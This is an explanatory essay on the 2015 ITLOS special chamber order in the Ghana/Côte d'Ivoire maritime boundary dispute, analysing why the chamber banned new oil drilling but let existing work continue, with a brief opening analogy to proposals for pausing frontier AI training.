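# Freezing new drilling but not ongoing operations: the 2015 Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire order and its parallel in AI

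## The dispute, the oil fields and the request to stop work

Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire are neighbours on the Gulf of Guinea in West Africa, and until 2017 they had no settled boundary at sea. Companies with Ghanaian licences found oil in waters that both countries claimed, and in 2014 Ghana began international proceedings to fix the boundary. The case went to a special chamber of five judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg set up under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS).

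The chamber took more than two years to decide the merits of the case, meaning where the boundary ran. In the meantime, Côte d'Ivoire asked for provisional measures, which are binding orders that last until the final judgment, to stop all Ghanaian oil work in the contested waters. On 25 April 2015 the chamber barred Ghana from new drilling but let work continue where drilling had already taken place.

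Some proposals to halt AI development would similarly stop the training of new, more powerful models but leave existing ones in use. The 2015 order is a well-documented case in which judges had to decide how much activity to freeze while the main question was still undecided, though it is not a legal precedent for AI.

### Two lines from one post

Both countries drew their claims from boundary post 55, a marker near the shore. The final claims appear in the chamber's judgment, ITLOS's *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary Between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire* (2017). Côte d'Ivoire asked for a straight line a little east of south, on a compass bearing of 168.7°. Ghana listed eight points, which put its line a little west of south, at an average bearing of about 192° out to 200 nautical miles (370 km).

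The disputed area is a long triangle between two lines that leave one point 23° apart. At 200 nautical miles out, the lines are nearly 80 nautical miles apart and the triangle covers about 27,000 square kilometres. Côte d'Ivoire's *Request for the Prescription of Provisional Measures* (2015) gives the area as approximately 30,000 square kilometres. The disputed area also continues past 200 nautical miles to the outer edge of the continental shelf. The continental shelf is the seabed and subsoil off a coast, and only the coastal state may explore and exploit its resources.

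Ghana called its boundary an equidistance line, a line on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Côte d'Ivoire objected that equidistance cut it off from the open sea, partly because its coast curves inward, and preferred a bisector, a line that halves the angle between the two coasts. Ghana (2015) complained in its written statement to the chamber that Côte d'Ivoire had proposed one north–south meridian in February 2009, a different meridian in May 2010 and the bisector only in November 2011.

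### Two histories of the same water

Ghana mainly argued that the chamber had no boundary to draw because the two countries had respected one since the 1950s. Each country's oil concessions stopped at that line. In the late 1970s the company Phillips held a block from each government, and the two blocks met there. Survey ships that had to cross the line to turn round asked permission first. Côte d'Ivoire had drilled at least 212 offshore wells, none of them in the area it later claimed. Both sides' arguments are in the tribunal's printed edition of the judgment, ITLOS's *Delimitation Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (2017).

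Ghana also cited a 1970 decree in which President Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire approved a concession for a group led by Esso. The decree described the concession's eastern edge as "the border line separating the Ivory Coast from Ghana". By Ghana's account, Côte d'Ivoire changed its position in February 2009 because Ghana had struck oil. The dates only partly fit this account. The Jubilee field, the big find of 2007, lies just outside the disputed area. Côte d'Ivoire dated the discovery inside the area to March 2009, a month after it had rejected Ghana's line.

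Côte d'Ivoire gave a different account. It said it had raised the maritime boundary in July 1988, at a meeting about the land border, and had proposed a line. It also said it had sent a telegram in 1992 asking both countries not to drill until they had settled the matter. Ghana answered that the telegram was an internal message, that nothing showed it had reached Accra, and that Ghana first saw the text at the hearing in 2015. As for the decree, Côte d'Ivoire had renewed the Esso permit in 1975 with an express reservation that the coordinates did not mark the limits of its national jurisdiction. It said internal conflict between 1992 and 2007 had drawn its attention away from the boundary. Ghana replied that the Ivorian state had continued to grant concessions and amend its petroleum laws throughout that period.

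Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire held ten rounds of formal talks between July 2008 and May 2014 without agreeing even on a method. Côte d'Ivoire asked Ghana to stop work in the area in 2009 and again in 2011.

In 2017 the chamber accepted much of Ghana's evidence but rejected its conclusion that the two states had tacitly agreed a boundary. The judges found that oil practice along the line had been mutual and consistent over a long period. But they held that proof of a tacit agreement must be compelling, and that oil practice alone cannot prove one because states may keep their licences apart out of caution. Ghana's conduct also counted against it. It first argued in 2011 that a tacit agreement existed, and in October of that year its energy minister wrote to the oil company Tullow that the two countries had "not yet delimited their maritime boundary".

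### From survey to first oil

How much work a halt would stop depends on how far an oil project has progressed. Work starts with a seismic survey, in which a ship sends sound into the seabed and records the echoes to map the rock below. If the map looks promising, the company drills exploration wells to find out whether oil or gas is there, what its properties are and whether it is worth extracting.

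In the development phase that follows, the operator drills the wells from which it means to produce, lays pipes on the seabed and connects everything to a production facility. A newly drilled well must be completed before it can be used. Côte d'Ivoire described completion as all the operations inside a well, after drilling, that prepare it for safe extraction. Crews may fracture the reservoir rock to improve the flow, and they install screens to hold back debris that would block the well. Drilling and completion are separate jobs, and months can pass between them. In the last phase, production, the operator extracts and processes the oil and gas.

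By February 2015 Ghana had licensed nine blocks lying wholly or partly in the disputed area, covering some 5,000 square kilometres, or about a sixth of it. Côte d'Ivoire said seven of the nine had been awarded in 2013 and 2014, which it took as evidence that Ghana was rushing to create a fait accompli. Ghana traced the operations to contracts it had signed between 2002 and 2009.

One project was far ahead of the rest. Tullow operated three fields called Tweneboa, Enyenra and Ntomme, known together as TEN, which lay entirely inside the disputed area. The other eight blocks were still at the exploration stage. Côte d'Ivoire gave these figures for wells already drilled:

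| Location | Type of well | Drilled by February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| TEN | Exploration | 12 |
| TEN | Development | 10 (of 24 planned) |
| Other eight blocks | Exploration | 12 |
| Total | | 34 |

The total is one party's count, and it changed. In the later proceedings, Côte d'Ivoire spoke of four drilling operations before 2009 and 34 more between 2009 and 2014, while Ghana said only that it had drilled over 20 wells.

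Ghana had approved the TEN development plan in May 2013, and by early 2015 the work was more than half done. The plan included over 150 km of pipe. Contractors were converting a tanker into a floating production vessel, due at the end of 2015, and Ghana expected them to start installing the subsea equipment in July 2015. Tullow aimed to deliver the project's first oil in mid-2016. Fourteen of the planned development wells had not yet been drilled. Companies also planned wells in four of the other blocks over the next two years, some as early as May 2015.

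### How the case reached the chamber

UNCLOS lets a state opt out of compulsory settlement of boundary disputes, and Ghana had done so in 2009. In September 2014 it withdrew the opt-out and started arbitration. The two countries were due to hold an eleventh round of talks at the end of that month, but on 19 September Ghana told Côte d'Ivoire that "unforeseen circumstances" prevented the meeting. A few hours later it delivered the arbitration papers. Within days Ghana's justice minister, Marietta Brew Appiah-Oppong, announced that oil companies could keep operating during the case.

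In December the two governments agreed to move the dispute from arbitration to a special chamber of ITLOS. Boualem Bouguetaia presided, with Rüdiger Wolfrum and Jin-Hyun Paik as the other two judges from the tribunal. Each government also picked a judge ad hoc, who sits for a single case. Ghana picked Thomas Mensah, and Côte d'Ivoire picked Ronny Abraham.

Côte d'Ivoire calculated that, under the February 2015 schedule, no judgment could come before the second half of 2017. By then, TEN would have been producing oil for about a year. Côte d'Ivoire warned that it would face a fait accompli, and on 27 February it filed its request for an interim decision under article 290(1) of UNCLOS.

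That article applies once a party has duly submitted a dispute to a court or tribunal that considers it has jurisdiction "prima facie", that is, on a first look. The court or tribunal may then order whatever provisional measures it "considers appropriate under the circumstances", either to protect the rights of each side or to keep the marine environment from "serious harm". The measures last until the final decision.

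Because the two purposes are joined by "or", a state that cannot prove a threat to the sea may still obtain an order to protect its rights, and a threat to the sea can justify an order whichever state turns out to own the seabed. Côte d'Ivoire relied on both grounds. The chamber found too little evidence of an imminent risk of serious harm to the environment, but it acted to protect Côte d'Ivoire's rights, applying tests of plausibility and irreparable harm.

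### What Côte d'Ivoire asked for and what it got

Côte d'Ivoire asked the chamber to require Ghana to:

1. suspend all ongoing oil exploration and exploitation in the disputed area;
2. grant no new permits for such work there;
3. prevent any use, to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment, of information from past, ongoing or future exploration;
4. take all necessary steps to preserve the continental shelf, its subsoil and the waters above it;
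5. refrain from any unilateral action that risked prejudice to Côte d'Ivoire's rights or might aggravate the dispute.

Ghana asked the judges to refuse all five. In its view the request amounted to closing large parts of an established offshore industry.

The chamber unanimously ordered five measures, which the tribunal summarized the same day in ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015). Ghana had to (a) ensure that neither it nor anyone under its control did any new drilling in the disputed area, (b) prevent exploration information that was not already public from being used against Côte d'Ivoire, and (c) monitor all its activities there strictly and continuously to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Both countries had to (d) take all necessary steps to prevent such harm and cooperate in doing so, and (e) pursue cooperation and avoid unilateral action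 that might aggravate the dispute.

The five measures do not include a full suspension, which was first on Côte d'Ivoire's list. The judges thought that stopping work on wells already drilled would cost Ghana heavily and could endanger the sea. The measures also do not ban new permits, although a company could not have used a new permit to drill.

### Timeline

Most of the dates below come from the tribunal's case page (ITLOS, *Dispute concerning delimitation of the maritime boundary between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire*). The findings in the last row are those ITLOS (2017) announced with the judgment.

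| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2014 | Ghana notifies Côte d'Ivoire that it is starting arbitration |
| 22 September 2014 | Ghana's withdrawal of its opt-out takes effect |
| 3 December 2014 | The two states agree to use a special chamber of ITLOS |
| 12 January 2015 | ITLOS forms the chamber |
| 27 February 2015 | Côte d'Ivoire requests provisional measures |
| 23 March 2015 | Ghana files its written statement in reply |
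| 29–30 March 2015 | The chamber hears both sides on the request |
| 25 April 2015 | The chamber issues its order |
| 25 May 2015 | Both states file their first reports on compliance |
| 4 September 2015 | Ghana files its main written case on the boundary |
| 4 April 2016 | Côte d'Ivoire files its answer, which includes a claim that Ghana broke the order |
| 23 September 2016 | At Côte d'Ivoire's request, the chamber's president asks Ghana for oil companies' reports on their work in the area |
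| 14 October 2016 | Ghana hands the reports over |
| 6–16 February 2017 | The chamber hears the case on the merits |
| 23 September 2017 | The chamber fixes the boundary and finds that Ghana violated neither Côte d'Ivoire's sovereign rights nor the 2015 order |

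## The harm that justified an interim order

The chamber banned new drilling nearly two years before it heard the two countries argue about the boundary. In April 2015 it could not say that Ghana was drilling in another country's seabed. It could say only that this might prove to be the case, and that a judgment in 2017 would then come too late to undo the damage. Its reasoning had five steps:

1. Côte d'Ivoire's claim to rights in the disputed area was plausible.
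2. Those rights would include deciding whether anyone drilled there, and sole access to information about the oil and gas in the ground.
3. Without an order, Ghana's activities would affect those rights before the final judgment.
4. No later payment could make good the effect.
5. A ban on new drilling, with limits on the use of information, would protect Côte d'Ivoire's possible rights without putting an undue burden on Ghana.

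The fifth step concerns the harm a halt would have done to Ghana, and it explains why the chamber let existing work continue. The other four concern the harm to Côte d'Ivoire, and Ghana disputed each of them.

### A plausible claim

A claimed right is plausible if it has enough support to deserve interim protection before it is proved. The chamber was satisfied that Côte d'Ivoire had "presented enough material" to make its claimed rights plausible, and that the measures it wanted would protect those rights. It did not rank the two countries' cases by strength. *ITLOS Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures with Respect to Oil and Gas* (Bankes, 2015), a legal analysis from the month after the order, sets out these passages. According to an *Introductory Note* on the tribunal's 2015 decisions, ITLOS had never before made plausibility a condition of interim measures.

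Ghana wanted the judges to examine Côte d'Ivoire's claim more closely. In its written statement, Ghana called the claim weak, given four decades of oil practice along the boundary Ghana claimed. It also quoted a 2006 opinion by Ronny Abraham, whom Côte d'Ivoire had since chosen to sit as a judge in the chamber. In that opinion, on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, Abraham wrote that a court cannot order a state to change its conduct without "some minimum review" of whether the other state's claimed rights exist.

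Philippe Sands, one of Ghana's lawyers, said on 29 March 2015 that if a plausible claim were enough to justify an order, Ghana could announce a claim to waters on the Ivorian side and come back for an order stopping all work there (hearing transcript, ITLOS, 2015). Michael Wood replied for Côte d'Ivoire the next day that the judges could call Côte d'Ivoire's claim implausible only by examining the central issues of the boundary dispute before either side had filed its full case (second ITLOS transcript).

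The chamber in effect sided with Wood, but it did not say how much material is enough. The outcome weakens Sands's scenario somewhat. If judges leave existing work alone, a late claimant cannot use an interim order to close a neighbour's industry, though it could still delay new wells.

The finding did not imply that Ghana had done wrong. Thomas Mensah, the judge Ghana had picked, voted for the order and added a separate opinion. The Business Analyst's *…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015), a newspaper report, quotes him as saying that the measures took due account of both sides' interests and recognized that Ghana's activities in the area were reasonable.

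### Urgency

According to the press summary of the order (ITLOS, 2015), the basic condition for interim measures is "a real and imminent risk that irreparable prejudice may be caused" to the rights in dispute. The chamber defined urgency as the need to avert such a risk before the final decision.

Article 290(1) of UNCLOS does not mention urgency, but Ghana showed that international courts had long required it, and complained that Côte d'Ivoire's written request never used the word. Ghana's main evidence that the request was not urgent was Côte d'Ivoire's delay. Côte d'Ivoire could have asked for interim measures as soon as Ghana began arbitration in September 2014. On 31 October it threatened to do so unless Ghana met its demands within two weeks, but it did not file until more than five months after the case began. Ghana added that nothing had changed in the meantime, and that companies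 had worked in the area for years without Côte d'Ivoire challenging them in any court.

Michel Pitron, for Côte d'Ivoire, answered with a definition of urgency from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court for disputes between states. In a 1991 case between Finland and Denmark about a bridge over the Great Belt strait, the ICJ had treated a matter as urgent if one side would probably harm the other's rights before the final decision. Pitron denied that the harm also had to be imminent. To rebut the claim that nothing had changed, he showed the judges maps of the disputed area with no wells in 1985, three by 2002, and some 30 more from 2010 to 2014.

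The chamber's definition combines Ghana's word "imminent" with Côte d'Ivoire's deadline, the final judgment. The deadline mattered more in this case, because companies planned to drill new wells and begin production at TEN before the chamber could give judgment. The definition does not test for promptness. Côte d'Ivoire's delay may cast doubt on how alarmed it was, but it did not make the wells less likely.

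### Lost revenue

Irreparable prejudice is harm to a right that neither money nor other redress could repair after the judgment. The simplest harm to assess was lost income. If Ghana produced oil that turned out to belong to Côte d'Ivoire, Côte d'Ivoire would lose the revenue from it, less production costs. Ghana called this a pure financial loss. Oil companies record what they extract, so accountants could calculate the loss at the end of the case.

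The chamber agreed that compensation could make up for lost revenue. If lost revenue had been the only harm, Côte d'Ivoire could not have obtained an order to protect its rights.

Alain Pellet, another of Côte d'Ivoire's lawyers, argued that the loss went beyond revenue. By its own account, Ghana had gained jobs and growth from the oil investment, and Côte d'Ivoire had no way to collect such benefits retroactively. Pellet also noted that Ghana's side had described the damage a halt would do to Ghana's economy as "inherently unquantifiable". If so, he argued, Côte d'Ivoire's losses were unquantifiable too. His demand for consistency was fair, but the chamber did not fully meet it. The chamber's finding on compensation covers only oil revenue, and it weighed Ghana's losses separately, as a burden that a halt would impose.

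### Changes to the seabed

Côte d'Ivoire argued that drilling is inherently irreversible because nobody can restore the rock, and the lining stays in the ground even after a crew plugs the well with cement. Pellet also cited the pipes and wellheads on the seabed, and the oil, which nobody could pump back in. He contrasted drilling with the Great Belt bridge and the Uruguayan pulp mills, where the ICJ had refused to stop construction because it could still order the builders to alter or remove the works after judgment.

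The chamber accepted this argument. It found that Ghana's exploration and exploitation would alter the physical characteristics of the continental shelf, and that "any compensation awarded would never be able to restore the status quo ante" (the earlier state) of the seabed and subsoil.

Ghana had an awkward objection to this, because Côte d'Ivoire itself wanted to license companies to drill in the area. Sands told the judges that this drilling would change the seabed in the same or similar ways, so the two countries were really arguing about who got the money. Pellet replied that Côte d'Ivoire wanted to decide its own petroleum policy. It claimed a right to choose whether to extract the oil at all, and if so when, how and on what conditions.

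The chamber did not answer Ghana's objection directly, but Pellet's reply suggests how it might have. A coastal state's rights over its shelf are exclusive, and article 81 of UNCLOS gives it the sole right to authorize drilling. On this view, the injury to Côte d'Ivoire is that another government made the decision to drill, which cannot be undone once the well exists. Ghana's objection does not remove this injury but does make it smaller, since if Côte d'Ivoire would have approved the same well in the same place, it has lost little beyond the revenue and the choice of contractor.

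Bankes also considers a company that has drilled a successful exploration well, where any prudent operator would go on to the next stage. Because the first well has already damaged the seabed, Bankes finds it hard to see how further drilling into the same structure does irreparable harm. This doubt applies most strongly to TEN, which already had 22 wells by Côte d'Ivoire's count. The chamber banned new drilling without distinguishing a first well in untouched rock from a twenty-third well in a half-built oil project.

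Côte d'Ivoire also said that haste and poor well completion by Ghana's contractors at the neighbouring Jubilee field had made some of the field's oil impossible to recover, and that the same companies were repeating their mistakes at TEN. Ghana denied this and pointed out that Tullow had operated in Côte d'Ivoire since 1997. None of the five measures dealt with Ghana's choice of contractors or how much oil they recovered.

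### Information about the oil

Côte d'Ivoire argued that a state negotiating with oil companies needs sole control of what surveys and wells reveal about its oil. Once the companies have the data, the state loses bargaining power to them, and in the worst case almost no investors remain interested. Côte d'Ivoire reasoned that lost bargaining power, unlike a fish stock that may recover, does not return by itself.

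Ghana replied that no article of UNCLOS creates a right to such information. Côte d'Ivoire could offer only an analogy with article 246(5), which lets a coastal state refuse research projects that bear directly on its natural resources. Ghana also said that Côte d'Ivoire had helped companies collect the data. As recently as February 2014, it had allowed Tullow to carry out a seismic survey covering TEN and had asked only for a map of the survey area. Ghana promised to record all the information and said it could hand it over if the chamber so ordered at the end of the case. Ghana saw no harm in the wait, since Côte d'Ivoire could not license the area to anyone before then.

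The chamber accepted Ghana's promise but found it insufficient. A later handover would give Côte d'Ivoire the data without taking it away from anyone else. The judges held that a coastal state's rights include everything necessary for and connected with exploring and exploiting its shelf, and that exclusive access to information was "plausibly among those rights". If Côte d'Ivoire won any part of the disputed area, the loss of that exclusivity could be irreversible.

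This finding rests on two plausible but unproved propositions: that Côte d'Ivoire owned part of the area, and that an owner has this particular right. The finding about the seabed rests only on the first, because UNCLOS expressly gives the coastal state control over drilling.

The chamber also did not answer part of Ghana's objection. Oil companies had held some of the data for years, and the judges did not explain what exclusivity was left to protect. Their remedy was correspondingly mild, as it restricted the use of information that was not yet public but did not forbid Ghana to gather more.

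### Two earlier decisions

Both countries argued at length about two earlier cases on oil exploration in disputed waters. The chamber mentioned neither of them in its order.

In 1976 Greece asked the ICJ to stop exploration in a part of the Aegean Sea where Greece and Turkey both claimed the continental shelf. Turkey was carrying out seismic surveys there. The ICJ refused. It saw no evidence that the surveys risked physical damage to the seabed, and Turkey was neither installing equipment on the shelf nor taking any of its resources. Greece had also claimed an exclusive right to information about the resources, but the ICJ said a breach of that right "might be capable of reparation by appropriate means".

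Côte d'Ivoire took the ICJ's Aegean decision as support, because Turkey had only surveyed, whereas Ghana was drilling and building. Pierre Klein, for Ghana, called this reverse reasoning. The ICJ had said that a survey without consent might infringe a state's rights, but that an infringement does not justify interim measures unless it threatens irreparable prejudice. It does not follow that any activity beyond a survey justifies them. Klein was right about the logic, but everything the ICJ had found missing in the Aegean was either happening at TEN or due to happen before the judgment.

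In the second case, between Guyana and Suriname, an arbitral tribunal set up under UNCLOS ruled in 2007 on what a state may do alone in disputed waters before a boundary is agreed. A state may generally carry out seismic surveys alone, but it needs the other state's agreement for anything that causes permanent physical change to the marine environment, such as producing oil or gas. The tribunal drew the line there partly to avoid stifling economic development during boundary disputes, which usually take a long time to resolve.

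Ghana objected that nobody in that case had asked for interim measures. The difference matters because, as the arbitrators wrote, the power to order such measures is exceptional and covers only activities that can cause irreparable prejudice. Any activity serious enough to justify an interim order will therefore also break the ordinary rule about disputed waters, but a state can break that rule without doing anything that would justify an interim order. Côte d'Ivoire still had to prove irreparable prejudice on the facts of its own case.

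| Decision | Question | On physical change | On information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegean Sea (ICJ, 1976) | Should the court order interim measures against exploration? | No evidence of a risk, so no measures | Later redress might repair a breach |
| Guyana v Suriname (arbitral tribunal, 2007) | What may a state do alone in disputed waters? | Permanent change requires the other state's agreement | Seismic surveys generally allowed |
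| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire (chamber, 2015) | Should the chamber suspend oil work until the judgment? | Money cannot restore the seabed, so no new drilling | Loss of exclusive access could be irreversible, so limits on use |

Bankes concludes that the 2015 order seems consistent with both earlier decisions, and in its treatment of physical change it largely is. All three sets of judges treated lasting alteration of the seabed as more serious than a survey. But the arbitrators in Guyana v Suriname had named oil production as an activity that needs consent, and the chamber still let Ghana go on to produce from wells it had already drilled. The chamber could ban new drilling because of the physical change it would cause, but it did not ban more because a wider ban would have caused Ghana losses and put the sea at risk.

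The chamber departed from the Aegean order on the question of information, as Côte d'Ivoire had urged. Côte d'Ivoire stressed that the ICJ had written only that a breach "might" be reparable. It said that Turkey alone had carried out the surveys, so no oil company had learned anything it could use against Greece. It also noted that the Aegean order predated UNCLOS and the modern offshore industry.

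The argument about oil companies is the most substantial of these because it identifies who would gain from the data. Greece had made much the same argument in 1976, when it told the ICJ that spreading the information would weaken its bargaining position with potential buyers of exploration licences. The ICJ was not persuaded, but the chamber took a different view without saying why. The two decisions differed less in practice, since neither the ICJ nor the chamber stopped seismic surveys.

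### The environmental ground

Côte d'Ivoire also argued for an order on the basis of the threat to the marine environment. The two sides disagreed about how severe the harm had to be. Alison Macdonald, for Ghana, spoke of serious and irreparable harm. Pellet, for Côte d'Ivoire, answered that UNCLOS requires only serious harm, which is what article 290(1) says. However, the claim failed on the evidence.

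Côte d'Ivoire relied largely on satellite images, which it said showed persistent pollution around the Jubilee field and traces of drilling mud and spilled oil at TEN. It also counted 21 whales washed up on Ghana's coast since production began at Jubilee. It added that Ghanaian law required no independent environmental audit of oil operations, and that the prevailing current would carry any slick west, towards protected wetlands on the Ivorian side.

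Ghana's lawyers replied that satellite images cannot reliably distinguish oil from algae. When an airline passenger reported an apparent slick near Jubilee, Ghana's environmental agency photographed it from the air, then inspected the site and found seaweed. Dead whales had also come ashore in Togo, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, and investigators had found no link with Ghana's oil industry. Macdonald observed that the whole allegation took up seven short paragraphs of the request, and that Côte d'Ivoire had never raised it in years of talks.

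Pitron replied that an urgent procedure was not suited to a dispute between experts. He also pointed out that Ghana's witnesses were its own officials and a Tullow executive. That was a reason to treat Ghana's evidence with care, but it did not strengthen Côte d'Ivoire's evidence.

The chamber found that Côte d'Ivoire had not produced enough evidence of an imminent risk of serious harm. But the judges said they were concerned about the risk of such harm, noted that UNCLOS obliges states to protect the marine environment, and called on both countries to act with "prudence and caution".

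ITLOS had used the same words in 2003, in a dispute over land reclamation near the Straits of Johor, when it held that prudence and caution required Malaysia and Singapore to exchange information and assess the risks together. Côte d'Ivoire's request quoted Vladimir Golitsyn, then the tribunal's president, as saying that such language amounts to a precautionary approach, which means guarding against serious harm before the proof is complete.

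In the 2015 order, this caution led to the measures on monitoring and cooperation. Pellet had asked for closer monitoring and said it would be even more necessary if the chamber refused to suspend production.

The drilling ban had a different basis, because a new well would certainly alter the seabed and the uncertainty was about who owned it. Pitron noted that Ghana had not contested the physical effects of drilling. A precautionary ban would have addressed harm that was itself in doubt, and Ghana could not have escaped it by proving ownership. The chamber's concern for the sea counted against the full suspension that Côte d'Ivoire wanted, because abandoning work on existing wells could itself have caused damage.

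## Why work already under way was allowed to continue

After finding that Ghana's drilling could irreparably harm Côte d'Ivoire's rights, the chamber could have stopped all the oil work, as Côte d'Ivoire asked, but it stopped only new wells. The judges explained why in paragraphs 97 to 102 of the order, which deal with the effects of a full halt, not with who owned the seabed.

The tribunal's rules allow judges to order something different from what a party has requested, so the chamber could grant only part of the halt Côte d'Ivoire had requested. It found that suspending work "in respect of which drilling has already taken place" would risk considerable financial loss for Ghana and the companies it had licensed. A suspension could also seriously endanger the marine environment, in particular because equipment would deteriorate.

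Those two findings led to the conclusion, as ITLOS summarized it, that a full suspension would prejudice the rights Ghana claimed and "create an undue burden on it", and could also harm the marine environment, but that a ban on new drilling was an appropriate way to preserve Côte d'Ivoire's rights.

Ghana had also used the words "undue burden" in its written statement, where it argued that a court must balance both sides' rights and must not burden one of them unduly. The chamber did not say how heavy a burden must be to count as undue, and it put no figure on Ghana's loss, although Ghana had supplied many figures.

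### The money

Most of them came from Paul McDade, Tullow's chief operating officer. Joseph Asenso of Ghana's finance ministry provided the revenue forecast.

| Amount | What it measures | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Over $4.5 billion | All investment made in reliance on the boundary Ghana claimed | Ghana |
| About $1 billion | Exploration and appraisal at TEN, 2006 to 2012 | Tullow |
| About $4 billion | Planned cost of developing TEN before first oil, without the lease of the production vessel | Tullow |
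| About $2 billion | The part of that $4 billion already spent | Tullow |
| Over $1.25 million a day | The rig that drills and completes the wells, with related services | Tullow |
| $1–2 billion | Extra cost of a suspension, before any effect on financing | Tullow |
| $2.2 billion | TEN's expected contribution to Ghana in 2017 | Finance ministry |

The companies had already spent their billions, whatever the chamber decided, so that figure is not the most useful measure of the harm a halt would have done. An oil field that starts late still produces oil, so a halt would have wasted the investment only if the project had collapsed or the equipment had become useless. Ghana argued that both could happen, because its partners might take their business elsewhere and the half-built infrastructure would degrade. It would then have to find new companies, accept worse terms and spend several years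 getting back to where it had been.

McDade's estimate of $1–2 billion is a better measure because it counts only the costs a suspension would add. It is also plausible. Keeping the rig idle on contract at $1.25 million a day would alone have cost Tullow about $1.1 billion over the 882 days between the order and the judgment, though Tullow would presumably have tried to release it sooner.

Côte d'Ivoire thought Ghana was exaggerating. According to the ITLOS transcript for the afternoon of 30 March, Alain Pellet had told the judges that morning that his side was asking for a delay of only about a year. He was presumably thinking of the gap between first oil, due in mid-2016, and a judgment in the second half of 2017. But this leaves out the construction still to be done. In April 2015, TEN was about 14 months away from first oil. If crews had stopped then and resumed at the same pace after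 the judgment of September 2017, first oil would have come around November 2018, nearly two and a half years late.

Philippe Sands replied for Ghana that suspending work midway would turn a going concern into "a graveyard concern", because an oil company cannot simply stop and start again a year or more later.

Ghana's account of the damage to its public finances deserves less weight. Clara Brillembourg, another of its lawyers, read out Asenso's statement that earmarked oil money was paying for every infrastructure project in the 2015 budget, and she warned of cuts to roads, schools and hospitals. But TEN was not yet producing in 2015. Ghana's oil income came from the Jubilee field, outside the disputed area, which had brought the state nearly $1 billion in 2014, according to the ITLOS transcript for 29 March. A halt at TEN would not have affected that income, but it would have removed expected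 growth. That growth mattered because Ghana had earmarked some of its future oil revenue to repay international bonds, and the $2.2 billion forecast for 2017 was more than its whole education budget for 2015.

Côte d'Ivoire called the witnesses' statements self-serving, but it did not ask to cross-examine anyone and offered no estimate of its own. There was also evidence independent of the witnesses. Tullow's shares lost over 6% of their value, or $308 million, on the day the market learned of Côte d'Ivoire's request, which suggests that investors took the threat seriously, though it does not measure the cost of a halt. The chamber's finding of a considerable loss was well supported, since even half of Tullow's lower estimate would have been $500 million.

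### The danger to the sea

The environmental reason had much weaker support. Ghana mentioned in its written statement that infrastructure would degrade, but as part of the cost of starting again. In the pages on the marine environment, Ghana defended the safety of its operations and did not argue that stopping them would be dangerous. When Brillembourg described the harm to Ghana on 29 March, she talked about contracts, budgets and debt. Sands told the judges the next day that "[e]quipment will degrade", but while discussing what the companies had invested.

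In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Mensah*, Mensah (2015), the judge Ghana had picked, reported Ghana's more specific argument that some of the wells already drilled could flood and seriously damage the marine environment. He cited no expert or study for it.

The claim is plausible. A well connects the sea with oil and gas under pressure, and only steel, cement and valves keep it closed. Corrosion and neglect can weaken all three. But the risk depends heavily on how the operator leaves the well, and crews routinely plug wells they plan to return to. An order that suspended the oil work but allowed inspection and maintenance would have removed much of the danger. Côte d'Ivoire did not explicitly propose that exception, but it asked for all steps necessary to preserve the seabed and the water above it, which could well have included looking after idle wells.

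The chamber seems to have demanded less of Ghana's environmental evidence than of Côte d'Ivoire's. It had found Côte d'Ivoire's evidence of pollution insufficient, yet it accepted that a halt "could" harm the sea. Côte d'Ivoire had to meet the treaty's standard because it was using environmental harm as a ground for an order. Ghana was using it as one consideration in the choice between a wide order and a narrow one, and a cautious judge may take account of an unproven danger when making that choice.

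Still, the finding is better understood as a precaution than as an established fact about the TEN wells. The chamber listed the risk to the sea separately from the burden on Ghana, so its decision to let existing work continue did not depend on the flooding claim alone.

### Rights on both sides

Ghana relied heavily on the plural wording of article 290(1), which covers the rights of both parties. If the seabed was Ghana's, a full halt would prevent it from using its own property until the case ended. Ghana quoted a 2014 order in a dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia, in which the ICJ said that interim measures must protect rights that may later turn out to belong to either side.

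Ghana's lawyers complained that Côte d'Ivoire had ignored this in its request and on the first day of the hearing. On the second day Pellet accepted that both countries' rights counted, but he maintained that Ghana's were "in no way threatened". Sands called that position untenable, and he had a point, because a state that is barred from working its own oil field for two years has lost something even if the oil is still there at the end.

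Mensah took the same view of the law, relying on a 1996 ICJ order in a dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria. He wrote that a court must weigh the two sides' claims against each other where they conflict. Abraham had said almost the same in his pulp mills opinion, so the judges chosen by the opposing sides had both endorsed weighing.

Mensah was franker than the chamber about the strength of the claims. He did not think that Côte d'Ivoire's claim had "serious prospects of success", but he agreed that it was plausible because he accepted that plausibility was the only test a court could apply before hearing the merits. He also agreed that some measures were appropriate because Ghana's activities posed an imminent risk to the rights Côte d'Ivoire claimed. He opposed both the suspension of all ongoing work and the ban on new permits.

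Mensah also wrote that the compromise took into account Ghana's argument that the work was legitimate and that Côte d'Ivoire had long known of it and acquiesced. This goes further than the chamber's five judges did together. They agreed on the measures, but their joint reasons concerned the burden of stopping the work, not whether it had been legitimate to start it.

### Why Ghana's losses counted

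The chamber appears to have applied a double standard. It discounted Côte d'Ivoire's lost oil revenue because money could compensate for it, but treated Ghana's financial loss as a reason to refuse a full halt.

The judges allowed ongoing work to continue largely because they considered each side's losses at different stages. A court may restrain a state only if there is a risk of irreparable harm, and the judges had already found such a risk to Côte d'Ivoire's rights over the seabed. They then had to decide what order was appropriate, and at that stage ordinary losses also mattered. A respondent can argue that a measure is too harsh without showing that its own loss would be irreparable.

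Côte d'Ivoire could also claim compensation from Ghana if it won the boundary case, but if Ghana won after a halt, nobody had promised to pay for the idle rig, the broken contracts or the years of delay. Those losses could be calculated, but that didn't oblige anyone to repay them. Some would also have fallen on oil companies, contractors and workers who were not parties to the case.

A weak point in this second answer is that nobody had yet decided whether Ghana would owe compensation for oil it had produced in good faith from what turned out to be its neighbour's seabed. Mensah thought that the chamber, by placing Ghana's promise about information on record, had underlined that Ghana might have to make reparations. But Ghana's promise to keep good records did not commit it to paying.

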